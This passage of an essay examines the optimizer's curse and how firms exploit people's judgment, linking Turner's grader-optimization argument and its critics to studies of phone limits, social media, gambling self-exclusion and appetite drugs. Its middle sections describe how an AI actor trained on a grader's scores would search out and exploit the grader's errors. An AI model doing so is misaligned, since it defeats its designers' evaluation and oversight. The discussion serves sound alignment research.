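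Suppliers are also subject to the optimizer's curse. Mudd and colleagues (2025) explain that companies running many online experiments overestimate the effect of the versions they select if they use the same experiments to select and measure them. The bias is larger when the measurements are noisier. A company with little data will often pick a version that did well by luck and has no special effect on people. With more data, the company gets better at finding what people really respond to, including what exploits errors in their judgment.

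Finally, it matters whether the person can stop the search or redirect it. If she buys the supplier's design and finds it worthless, she can refuse the next one, so a supplier that needs repeat customers has to offer some value. This fails when experience doesn't reveal the value, as with a slot machine's odds. It also fails when the product affects the decision to stop, because she decides with the same evaluator the product is influencing. Redirecting a search gives her more control than stopping it, since she can change what the generator is rewarded for. Examples are a customer asking a baker for less salt, or a patient telling her doctor that she cares more about sleeping well than about a small reduction in pain.

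### Mixed cases

A man has a few opioid tablets left over from an operation. On a bad evening he takes one, because he remembers how little bothered him while he was on them. The idea was his own, and no one else profits from it. If he wanted a few hours of relief and got them, he judged the tablet correctly.

But the tablet also affects his judgment. While it lasts, his job, his evening and the idea of another tablet may all seem better than they would if he were sober, so his ratings then are a poor guide to whether he should do it again. Someone who drinks coffee before a long drive doesn't have this problem, because she wants to stay awake and can tell whether she did.

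He learns quickly from each tablet which dose and which evenings work best, and his ability to stop may decline as he goes on. This is about as close as a person's own planning comes to a search for inputs that their own evaluator overrates. It would fully be such a search if he took the tablet in order to rate his life highly, whatever his life was like. Wanting relief from a bad evening is a different aim, though a man who says he wants to feel that everything is fine could mean either. If he later buys from a dealer who keeps whichever mixture brings customers back, the dealer is searching as well.

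Shopping combines the two kinds of search differently. Suppose ten suppliers each pick, from 1,000 designs, the one that shoppers overrate most, and a shopper takes the product she rates highest of the ten. Its rating averages about 4.9 and its value about 1.45, which is still more than the 0.60 she would get from three plans of her own. She overrates all ten products by nearly the same amount, so the differences between her ratings mostly reflect differences in value. This resembles Smith and Winkler's point about shared errors. Competition between sellers can therefore help her even if they are all trying to exploit her.

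Her comparison between the products and everything else is much less reliable. If all ten were worth three points less, her favourite would be worth about −1.55, but she would still rate it about 1.9, well above the 1.20 of her best plan for the day. So a shopper may be good at picking the best of ten brands of crisps but bad at deciding whether to have crisps. The result also assumes that suppliers are equally good at exploiting her. If one is much better than the rest, she will tend to choose its product, whatever it is worth.

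When a feed is trained on someone's own clicks, it is harder to say who is doing the searching, because she supplies the data. The company trains the feed to increase engagement. The program chooses from far more posts than she could look through, and it gets feedback on her in particular every time she scrolls. She can close the app or mute an account, but usually she can't change what the program is trained to increase. One could argue that the feed still extends her own planning, as a shopping list does, since it only brings her more of what she has chosen before, but she writes a shopping list for her own ends rather than a company's.

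The answers change if the same program runs on her own computer and learns only from her answer each morning to the question of whether yesterday's reading was worth the time. It still generates the options, and it can still find posts that she overrates. But it gets one answer a day instead of hundreds of clicks, it benefits only from errors she still makes the next morning, and she can change the question whenever she likes. Such a program would be much closer to her own planning, even though someone else wrote every post it showed her.

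## What the grader-optimization argument says about human judgment

In three essays from late 2022 (the first written with Garrett Baker), Turner considered AI systems with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. For example, designers who want diamonds might build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, then train the actor to look for plans with high scores. Turner argued that if such a system is capable enough, it won't make diamonds, because the actor optimizes for high scores rather than diamonds.

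He makes four claims. An actor that aims for high scores from a grader will search for the grader's errors. Any grader people could build would make serious errors on some of the plans possible in the real world. People use ratings without aiming for high ones. And agents that can think about their own thinking avoid inputs that would fool their values.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner illustrates the search for errors with a parable about a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first son value-child and the second evaluation-child.

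At first, both boys work hard. Evaluation-child chooses plans by imagining how his mother would rate them. As he gets to know her better, he finds that she gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near his gym teacher, because she has a crush on the teacher that affects her judgment without her noticing. He works a little less and spends more time near the teacher. Much later, when he is much smarter, he studies how she arrives at her ratings. He might find that if he scribbles odd symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees, his model of her gives a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. He has no reason to ignore this, since all he wants is a high rating.

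The symbols are of no use to value-child, who also compares plans but does so to get work done. In Turner's example, value-child's friends start talking about the video game Fortnite one morning. He predicts that the conversation will leave him daydreaming in maths class, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and walks away.

Evaluation-child doesn't tamper with his mother or her ratings. The grader doesn't have to exist, and could be a rule that scores a plan by how highly Albert Einstein would rate it after thinking about it for a while. Turner's argument also isn't about training, since rewarding an AI system for touching a diamond may produce a system that wants diamonds, rewards or something else.

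### Why a better grader doesn't help

Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. His main reason is the number of possible plans. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10 billion plans of ten steps and 10 billion times as many of twenty. The grader can misjudge most of them without harm, but it fails if even one bad plan scores higher than the best good one.

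Turner imagines a grader made of people who spend 5,000 years studying each plan. Some sequence of actions would probably impair these people, making them stop early and write down a huge number as their rating. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, replied that he would spend the first 4,999 years improving his own judgment, then refuse to look at the plan if he still wasn't sure he could do so safely. Turner answered that this would fail unless the whole procedure was perfectly robust.

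Simpler goals don't seem to help either. Turner thinks a superintelligent actor would also exploit graders that score simple goals, such as petting dogs or moving a single strawberry, so he blames aiming at grades, not the complexity of human values. He makes an exception for an actor with only a few possible actions, which has few ways to exploit its grader. He also excepts a grader that gives 1 to a single exactly described plan and 0 to everything else. This leaves nothing to exploit, but the grader's designers must already know the plan they want.

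The Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse has the same weakness, because a wide enough search will find plans that the remedy discounts too little.

### Choosing by a rating without aiming at it

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains work, objected that people choose plans more or less by optimizing for the output of a grader. Turner disagreed strongly, and on 26 December 2022 he added a clarification to the first essay. He used "grader optimization" to mean that the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor optimizes. If he thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he is not a grader-optimizer. He would be one if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would evaluate as most fun.

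Turner tests the distinction on two men called Bill. One Bill finds his workshop windows smashed and his diamonds gone, and considers what to do, including calling the police. The other lies on his bed, wants only to believe he has diamonds, and has studied psychology and neuroscience to get better at deluding himself. Only the second is a grader-optimizer. The man with the leftover opioid tablets resembles the first Bill if he wants relief from a bad evening, and the second if he wants to feel that everything is fine whether or not it is.

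People who don't aim for high ratings still suffer from the optimizer's curse. Turner might pass over the best of three research projects because he was grumpy when he considered it. He expects to make an occasional serious mistake this way, but not a fatal one, because the plans he considers contain fairly small errors.

In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022), Turner argues that choosing what to think about next is itself a decision, influenced by a person's values like any other. He imagines an AI system that wants diamonds and could think about either better manufacturing methods or plans that involve simulating a manipulative superintelligence. It predicts that if it considered the second kind of plan, the superintelligence would trick it and it would end up with fewer diamonds, so it works on manufacturing. Turner also imagines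 a kind man who becomes abusive towards his wife whenever they stay in a particular holiday home. If he knows this about himself, he will avoid the house.

Turner quotes a more formal version by Vivek Hebbar, in which an evaluator is asked to rate the plan "search widely and do whatever this evaluator rates highest". If the evaluator accounts for its own flaws, it will rate that plan low. In the earlier model, someone who knew her errors were heavy-tailed would consider only two plans, but if they followed a bell curve, she would do better with a longer list. She therefore has to know roughly what kind of errors she makes to protect herself.

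### How value-child can go wrong

A commenter called tailcalled imagined value-child reading some popular neuroscience, concluding that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that value-child could make this terrible mistake, though he would not have been looking for one.

Turner conceded more about the case where someone wants value-child to work as little as possible and controls what value-child observes. There, Turner expects value-child's own reasoning to lead him to inputs that fool him. A slot player who draws a reasonable conclusion from weighted reels is in much the same position.

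Turner also thinks that one of a person's values can lead her to plans that falsely appear to serve another. Someone who likes luxury may talk herself into buying a gold laptop by dwelling on how the purchase will stimulate the economy and so help people. This is ordinary motivated reasoning. Turner expects it to disappear in agents intelligent enough to settle conflicts between their values openly, but people aren't yet that intelligent. A person's planning can therefore include some search for plans she will misjudge, even if nobody is selling her anything.

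### Firms as actors and customers as graders

To apply the argument to products, we can treat the firm as the actor and the customer's evaluator as the grader.

| | Turner's AI system | Slot machine | Chatbot trained on ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actor | The part that proposes plans | The manufacturer trying out designs | The company's training process |
| Grader | The part that scores plans | The player's evaluator | The users' evaluators |
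| Score | Predicted diamonds | Time and money spent | Thumbs-up |
| What a high score should indicate | Real diamonds | An evening the player is glad of | Honest, useful answers |

On this reading, products support the claim that no grader is robust. Players misjudged weighted reels, and the simulated users gave a thumbs-up to bookings that didn't exist. A much less capable searcher than the one Turner has in mind was able to find these errors.

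The same cases do not show that people aim at their own ratings. When evaluation-child discovers the symbols on the blackboard, his mother's judgment fails, but she was not searching for symbols that would fool her. A slot player is in the mother's position because the manufacturer did the searching, so she is not a counterexample to Turner's view of people.

Firms can resemble either child. One baker wants to make good bread and uses sales to learn whether he is succeeding, while another cares only about sales. They may bake the same loaf for years, until the second learns that he sells more by pumping the smell of baking into the street.

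Competition may favour the second baker. Dai argued similarly that an AI system that doesn't try to pick the highest-scoring plan will lose to one that does. Turner replied that considering every plan wastes effort, because an agent that does so must also protect its own judgment against the most misleading ones. This reply doesn't apply to firms, because the judgment they might exploit is their customers', and the effort of protecting it falls on the customers.

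### Where the comparison is loose

Turner's argument concerns what a single agent wants, but a food company may keep whichever recipe sells best even if everyone who works there wants to make good food. Turner once said that a system could be a grader-optimizer "de facto" by always taking the highest-scoring option. A company that mechanically followed its sales figures might qualify because of how it selects recipes, whatever its staff wanted.

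The actor in his argument also searches through imagined plans and can consider an enormous number of them with little effort, whereas Moskowitz's firm had to mix every version of Dr Pepper it wanted to test and find people to taste it. Real tests do have one advantage for a firm, which is that a recipe that wins a tasting has already worked on real people. A trick that works on evaluation-child's model of his mother might not work on her, just as some images computed to fool a neural network fool only the network.

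Firms also have to pay for what they make, and they can lose customers who are disappointed or prefer a competitor. Evaluation-child faces no similar limits, since his imagined mother never learns from her mistakes. Because firms are limited in these ways, their products support only a weak version of the claim about graders, that a modest search can find errors in people's judgment. Turner's argument depends on errors so large that a disastrous plan outranks every good one, and people eating too many crisps is not evidence of errors that large.

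Turner's practical advice to AI designers is not to build the actor at all. He compares a system in which one part tries to fool another to a toaster with a small refrigerator added to cool the toast. Customers can't follow this advice, because the firms already exist. Dai raised the similar case of charitable funders, who receive proposals written to impress them and try to make their assessments harder to manipulate. Turner agreed that this was right in a world where some people seek status and power, but he objects to creating such adversaries on purpose.

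### Do people fool themselves without help?

Dai's main objection was that people often fall for scams, join cults or invent crazy ideologies, even though they already plan the way Turner describes. Turner answered that in most of these cases, other people had shaped the ideas to win over their victims. Dai thought that this might be true of Scientology, but that many harmful religions and philosophies began with people sincerely trying to answer hard questions. He also mentioned Heaven's Gate, an American cult whose members killed themselves in 1997.

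Turner conceded that people sometimes fall for adversarial inputs, and said the argument had led him to think dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed. He added that the major religions had presumably been shaped by how well they spread, without anyone planning it.

That kind of selection counts as outside optimization, for the same reason that the evolution of the cuckoo's call does. But it can't explain why the first person believed the idea, because the idea had not yet spread. It is also too easy an explanation, since every popular belief has spread, including the true ones.

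Turner and Dai may both be right, because their claims are about different things. Suppose that each year one person in a million thinks of an idea that is both harmful and very persuasive. Any one person's thinking is then quite safe. But in a country of 60 million, about 60 people a year will have such an idea, and the most persuasive ideas will spread furthest. Turner had said that people's lapses of this kind didn't seem important for his original point, which was about systems that aim at grades. Dai countered that an AI system as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and so might come across dangerous ideas about as often, without looking for them. This doesn't refute Turner's point about grades. But if Dai is right, the safety of one person's plans for Saturday tells us little about the safety of a much larger search, even when nobody is trying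 to exploit anyone.

### The conflict with the designer

Byrnes also argued that Turner had not removed the conflict between designer and system. Suppose Byrnes builds an AI system that wants diamonds, but its idea of a diamond differs slightly from his, so it might fill a warehouse with stones that he doesn't count as diamonds. He would say it had exploited a loophole, but by its own standard it would have found an excellent way to make diamonds. A grader with the wrong idea of a diamond would lead to the same result. According to Byrnes, the conflict seems to vanish only because Turner's description leaves out the programmer, who is still there "off-stage".

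Turner had answered a similar objection with the example of a child who likes mocha when his father likes latte. The child isn't searching for drinks that his father would wrongly approve of. Turner also imagines two people fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink stones and the other white. Given enough power, both would make diamonds, whereas an AI system that wanted high evaluations would not. These examples show that having different values from someone is not the same as exploiting their judgment, but they don't show that the designer would be happy with the result, which was Byrnes's concern.

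In the human case, natural selection takes the place of the designer. Couples who use contraception are exploiting a loophole if the standard is reproduction, but not by their own standards. Byrnes's objection therefore matters a great deal to someone designing a mind, but much less to whether people exploit their own judgment.

After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed most of their disagreement to his own unclear writing. Byrnes later distinguished doing what one feels motivated to do, which everyone does almost by definition, from planning how to feel good about one's own thoughts, which he said describes hedonists. Turner replied that he had kept expecting to find a point of disagreement but hadn't. They seem to agree that brains contain something like a grader, and that most people don't make its output their goal.

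### Turner's own program

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked how the mother would produce value-child in the first place. She might accidentally produce a boy who values challenging work, signs up for harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.

Turner replied that values needn't be perfect. In his view, a value is a large collection of habits that influence decisions. Someone who likes sweets may grab one when she sees it, plan to buy some when she is hungry and salivate when she hears the word. If she stopped salivating at the word, she would still like sweets. Shah answered that the problem was mistaken rewards, not missing habits. A trainer who mistook pictures of diamonds for real ones might reward the system for making pictures, and it would then use all its intelligence to make more.

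Shah also objected to Turner's sketch of a program, meant to show how a system like value-child might plan. The program starts with an empty plan and generates five possible changes. It predicts the consequences of each, accepts the first one that its "diamond shard", the part that values diamonds, rates above the current plan, and then repeats. Shah said this looked like a standard program for getting high scores from an evaluator, and asked why it wasn't a grader-optimizer.

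A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that none of the changes makes the plan better or worse, and that each one raises or lowers the evaluator's error by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The program accepts only changes that look like improvements, and each of these raises the error by about 0.8 on average. After examining only about 20 changes and accepting ten, it overrates the plan by about 8, compared with 3.24 for the best-rated of 1,000 unrelated plans. Revising a plan step by step can therefore build up large errors even if the planner never aims at a high rating. A person who keeps adjusting a holiday plan until it feels perfect runs the same risk, unless she also checks it against something other than her feelings, such as the price of the flights.

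Turner admitted that he was still somewhat confused about the exact distinction he wanted to draw and didn't have a good definition. His partial answer was based on where plans come from. A vegan activist and a businessman think of different plans because experience has taught them to pursue different things. Similarly, a system rewarded for making diamonds will tend to think of ways to make diamonds, while one rewarded for high grades will tend to think of ways to influence the grader.

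Shah accepted most of this but didn't see how it changed the conclusion. He still couldn't find a definition of grader-optimizers that included systems aiming at human approval but excluded Turner's program.

The lack of a definition makes the claim about people harder to test, but Turner's partial answer suggests something researchers could look for. If people don't aim at their own ratings, plans for making themselves overrate their lives should seldom occur to them, even when such plans would work.

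### From habits to explicit goals

In a comment on *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Thane Ruthenis argued that Turner's account fits most people most of the time, but not when they are at their most effective. He imagines that a pandemic closes value-child's school and the boy goes to live on a tropical island with his grandmother, who bakes him cakes and never disciplines him. Most of the habits that kept the boy working depended on school. But the boy can notice that he values hard work, adopt it as an explicit goal and watch for new distractions.

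An explicit goal can also be taken too far. Ruthenis gives the example of a kind person who is used to not killing, cheering people up and being a good friend. He sums up these habits as utilitarianism, drops the rules that don't fit, and becomes a well-meaning extremist. Another commenter replied that existing values influence which explicit goals a person adopts, and doubted that many people abandon their early values for an ideology. He thought most people who profess one still make decisions much as before. Neither offered evidence of how often it happens. In a later comment on one of his essays, Turner called it a useful insight into agents "like humans sometimes", which allows that people may plan in different ways at different times.

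Explicit goals can turn a person into a grader-optimizer in a small way. A woman who wants to be healthier might decide to take 10,000 steps a day. On a wet evening she might walk around her kitchen to reach that number, which does her some good. But if she sits on the sofa and swings the arm with her step counter on it, she is pursuing a higher count rather than better health, and she has discovered by herself that the counter records arm swings as steps.

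But an explicit goal can also protect people when their habits don't alert them to a problem. Ruthenis describes someone who hates spiders but agrees to sleep in a haunted house to win a bet. He doesn't picture the house in detail, so he doesn't think of spiders until he wakes up with one on his nose. If he had made it a rule to check his plans for spiders, he would have realised that an abandoned house probably had some. Similarly, a slot player who waits to feel uneasy before stopping may never feel that way at a machine designed to keep her comfortable. If she decided before leaving home to stop after an hour, she can check the time instead of relying on how she feels.

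## Whether people steer away from products they think exploit them

Turner claims that reflective agents avoid inputs that would fool their own values. If this is true of people, we would expect them to avoid products that they think will keep them engaged longer than they would endorse, or to arrange beforehand for something to stop them. An economist who treats purchases as the best evidence of what people want would expect this to be rare, since few people pay to be kept from things they like.

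### Limits on one's own phone

In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song asked about 2,000 American adults to install an app that recorded their screen time (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day.

A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily time limits. Changes took effect the next day, so nobody could raise a limit as soon as it became annoying. When the time ran out, most people could get more after a delay of up to 20 minutes, but some couldn't get any. The researchers encouraged people to set limits but didn't pay them to. In the last three weeks of the study, 78% of the group still had limits that would have restricted their original use.

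Over 12 weeks, people with access to limits spent 22 minutes (16%) less a day on the six apps than people without it. Their limits would have cut their earlier phone use by 53 minutes a day, but they often gave themselves extra time. They spent about 12 of the 22 minutes on other apps on the same phone.

After three weeks with the limits, participants chose between keeping them for another three weeks and receiving various sums of money. On average they gave up $4.20 to keep the limits, and 20% gave up more than $10. This helps answer the objection that choosing a limit represents a person no better than opening Facebook does, because participants still valued the limits after living with them. Those with limits also reported that their screen time had moved closer to what they considered ideal.

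In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers paid some participants about $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that, so using the apps is evidently habit-forming.

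Participants predicted quite accurately that the payments would lower their use even after the payments ended. They also knew about the payments three weeks ahead, and could have made the money easier to earn by starting to break the habit early. But their early reduction was only about 12% of what Allcott and colleagues calculated for people who fully act on what they know about their habits.

This is a difficulty for Turner's account, which depends on people's predictions about themselves influencing what they do. These participants predicted correctly but mostly didn't act on the prediction. They did much better when someone gave them a tool and guided them through a form asking how much time they wanted to spend, and Allcott and colleagues suspect the tool would have had a smaller effect without the form.

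The two treatments give an estimate of how strong the temptation was. A price of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes, and the limits reduced it by 22. If responses are proportional, the limits removed temptation worth about $2.50 × 22/56, or a dollar for each hour of use. Habit adds to the effect. In the researchers' model, an extra minute a day for three weeks leads to about 0.34 extra minutes a day in the next three weeks and 0.10 in the three after that. If temptation continues, these additions accumulate, and the long-run effect is about twice the immediate one. The model's main estimate is that without self-control problems people would use the six apps 48 minutes a day less, so these problems account for 31% of use.

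That figure depends on simplifying assumptions and comes from volunteers who answered Facebook and Instagram advertisements during the first months of the pandemic. A self-control problem here means using something more than one would have chosen in advance, which can happen with a web browser as well as with a feed designed to hold attention. The experiment shows that many people want to use less than they do, but participants were not asked whether they blamed the companies. The estimate also partly supports the economist's view, because it implies that people would have chosen about two-thirds of their use in advance.

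### When leaving alone is worse than staying

A time limit doesn't help a student who is on TikTok because everyone she knows is there. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers might carry out some of their choices for real money. The table gives the averages for each platform's users.

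| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the student | Needs to receive $55 | Needs to receive $47 |
| The student, after others have also been asked to leave | Needs to receive $39 | Needs to receive $37 |
| All participating students, including her | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user is $55 better off using the app than being off it while others stay, but $24 worse off than if nobody at her university used it. Being off it while others stay is therefore about $79 worse for her than a campus without TikTok. The same calculation gives $53 for Instagram.

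A student in this position may not be misjudging anything. Staying is her best choice given what everyone else is doing, so it isn't evidence against Turner's prediction. The result also doesn't show that TikTok is an adversarial input for her. It is much stronger evidence against the argument that people must benefit from what they choose to use. About nine in ten users would have needed payment to leave on their own, yet 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid to have everyone leave.

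In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked people why they kept using a platform they wished did not exist. The most common answer was fear of missing out, which 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users gave as their main reason. They may be right about how much they would miss, or they may overestimate it. If they overestimate it, the platform benefits from their misjudgment.

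Companies can also profit by making life without a product worse. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which display messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue, so everyone in a conversation can see who doesn't have an iPhone. A company can win a sale by lowering people's rating of the alternative as well as by raising their rating of the product, and even judging the product carefully doesn't protect people from the first tactic.

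The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Only 57% of people who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The researchers also said they would shut down accounts across a campus only if two-thirds of its students joined, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45%. Those who thought a shutdown was more likely wanted it more, so doubt that it would happen probably made the reported sums too small.

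The answers for TikTok also depended on the question. Although 60% of its users would pay to have everyone leave, only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the two figures were closer, at 46% and 57%. General hostility to technology doesn't explain the results, since people placed a large positive value on map apps and only 5% wanted a world without them.

Leaving together may not free up as much time as people hope. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a challenge in which groups of peers cut their use of TikTok and Instagram at the same time. More of their time moved to other social apps than in earlier experiments where people quit alone. If people use an app mainly to be where their friends are, a group that leaves one platform may move to another together.

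### Signing up to be turned away

Gamblers can use self-exclusion, an agreement that a casino or betting site will refuse them for a fixed period. In *International Prevalence of Self-exclusion From Gambling* (2023), Bijker, Booth and colleagues combined population surveys, most from Australia and New Zealand, and found that only 0.26% of adults had excluded themselves. The share was about 15% among people with problem gambling and 2.5% among those at moderate risk.

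The low figures don't show that the other 85% were content, because only about 11% of gamblers knew that self-exclusion existed. Some programmes also required gamblers to register in person at each venue and supply a photograph, which many were ashamed to do, while placing another bet takes only the press of a button.

Those who do sign up tend to do so late. Their most common reason is financial trouble, so they have usually lost a lot of money already. Turner's example of the man who becomes abusive in one holiday home assumes he knows this about himself, which he could have learned only by going there. Self-exclusion suggests that people often need many visits to learn such a thing, and that each visit costs money they would need to recover.

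Sweden removed some of the obstacles in 2019 with a national register called Spelpaus. One online form blocks a person from all licensed gambling sites and from the state casinos. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of 1,505 people who had gambled in the past year, 9% of whom had used the register. Of the 198 respondents whose answers indicated problem gambling, 75 (38%) had excluded themselves. This is much higher than the international figure, but the respondents came from a market research panel, and Bijker and colleagues left such panels out because they tend to overstate gambling. A simpler form probably helps, though the comparison can't show by how much.

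About half of the Swedes who excluded themselves from gambling still gambled during the exclusion, most often at online casinos. The register can't block foreign sites without a Swedish licence. Breaches are also common where staff have to recognise people at the door. *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* cites a review in which 8 to 55% of people got back into casinos that had agreed to refuse them.

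Self-exclusion seems to do some good. *One Decade of Self Exclusion* (2010) followed up 113 people who had barred themselves from Missouri's casinos up to ten years earlier. Most had reduced their gambling and had fewer problems with it, even though half of those who tried to get back in succeeded. The study concluded that signing up had helped more than enforcement had. Perhaps people sign up when they are already determined to stop, and would have cut down anyway.

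A comparison group helps separate these explanations. *Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers* used seven years of account records to compare people who excluded themselves with similar players who didn't. Self-exclusion reduced gambling in the long term, but among the heaviest gamblers it reduced only the time they spent, not the money. One reason was that heavy gamblers who never excluded themselves also cut back. A before-and-after study would have attributed the self-excluders' entire reduction to self-exclusion.

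Companies sometimes keep pursuing people who try to avoid their products. By December 2025, over 53,000 Australians had joined BetStop, a national self-exclusion register for phone and online betting. Shepparton News, a regional newspaper, reports that an official review found several serious breaches in which gambling companies targeted people on the register. These people had done what Turner's argument predicts, but the companies kept looking for ways to win them back without their consent.

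### Changing the appetite itself

Drugs such as semaglutide imitate GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. A person who takes one changes her evaluator, in the terms used here, so she responds differently to the same food.

In *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, researchers randomly assigned 114 adults to a placebo, tirzepatide (which imitates GLP-1 and a second gut hormone) or an older drug. After three weeks, tirzepatide had reduced intake at an unlimited lunch by about 525 kcal compared with the placebo. People taking it ate less because food attracted them less. They reported fewer cravings and reacted less to food around them, but they didn't report restraining themselves any more than before.

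Semaglutide has similar effects. In a 2017 trial summarised in *Nutrition Strategies for Next-Generation Incretin Therapies*, 30 adults with obesity ate 24% less over a day on the drug than on a placebo. According to *Changes in Eating Behavior and Food Preferences After Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Initiation*, short-term treatment also weakens people's preference for fatty, energy-dense foods, the foods that led people to overeat in the feeding trials.

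In STEP 5, a two-year trial, 88 people on semaglutide and 86 on a placebo answered questions about their eating. *Beyond Weight Loss* reports that the semaglutide group still had better control of cravings at the end, but its advantage in hunger and fullness was significant only at week 20. In *Abstracts from the 7th UK Congress on Obesity 2022*, the researchers describe the craving results as exploratory and don't correct them for the number of comparisons made.

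Turner expects the man with the holiday home to avoid the house and also to try to get rid of the impulse. Someone who takes a drug to crave crisps less is doing much the same. But most people take these drugs to lose weight or improve their health. An economist could say that such a person enjoyed every packet, disliked only the weight, and found the drug an easier way to lose it. The trials can't rule this out, because they measured cravings but not why people wanted them gone. Better evidence would come from people who stay on a drug for relief from thinking about food, even after it has stopped changing their weight.

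### People who don't ask for protection

Many people don't think they need protection from these products. At the start of the phone experiment, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and 34% had no interest in limiting their use. Some Instagram users would have wanted payment to give it up even if everyone else on campus did the same.

People seem to be fairly good judges of whether they need protection from their phones. On an index that combined addiction, wellbeing and similar measures, both the limits and the payments helped people who had wanted to restrict their use two to three times as much as people who hadn't. Participants also underestimated their future use of the apps by only 4%.

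Demand for protection is much less informative when the product hides the error. Weighted reels give slot players no reason to sign an exclusion form if they don't realize the reels are misleading them, and people who overeat without noticing won't look for a way to stop. Turner's prediction covers only the weaknesses people can foresee, much as birds evolve resistance to cuckoos only where there are cuckoos. A lack of demand for protection could therefore mean either that people are judging a product well or that they haven't discovered how they are misjudging it.

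### Rules that apply to everyone

Rules about design can reach people who would never ask for help. Since October 2021, Britain's Gambling Commission has banned online slot games from spinning more than once every 2.5 seconds, from playing automatically, and from celebrating a payout no bigger than the bet. The last rule stops games from presenting a loss as a win, so players no longer have to know about the trick to avoid it. Informed players lose little under this rule except some celebratory music. The speed limit is harder to justify to someone who likes fast games and can afford them.

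Food rules address different parts of the problem. Since 2016, Chile has required black warning labels on packaged foods high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories. The labels help shoppers who lack this information, but not those who have it and still can't stop. Britain's tax on sugary soft drinks, which began in 2018, rises with the sugar content. This gave manufacturers a reason to look for recipes with less sugar, and many cut the sugar in their drinks, without requiring anything of the people who drink them.

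Governments have also challenged the design of social media. More than thirty American states jointly sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it built features to keep young people on Instagram and Facebook. In February 2024, the European Commission opened an investigation of TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, partly over whether its design is addictive. Such cases can decide whether a company broke the law, but measuring how much a feature increases use, and whether people would miss it, would take an experiment like the one on phone limits.

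Bursztyn's results give a reason for rules that apply to everyone, even when every user is fully informed, because a student who deletes her own TikTok account can't make the rest of the campus leave. Bursztyn and colleagues favour restricting the features that make people afraid of being left out. That would keep the app available to those who enjoy it and make it easier for others to quit.

A uniform time limit would be much cruder. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2019 would have banned infinite scrolling and set a default limit of 30 minutes of social media a day. Participants in the phone experiment spent an average of 69 minutes a day on Facebook alone, and even those who thought they used their phones too much wanted to cut back by only about a third. A default that people can change burdens them less than a ban, but the 42% who were content with their use would have to opt out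 of a limit they didn't need.
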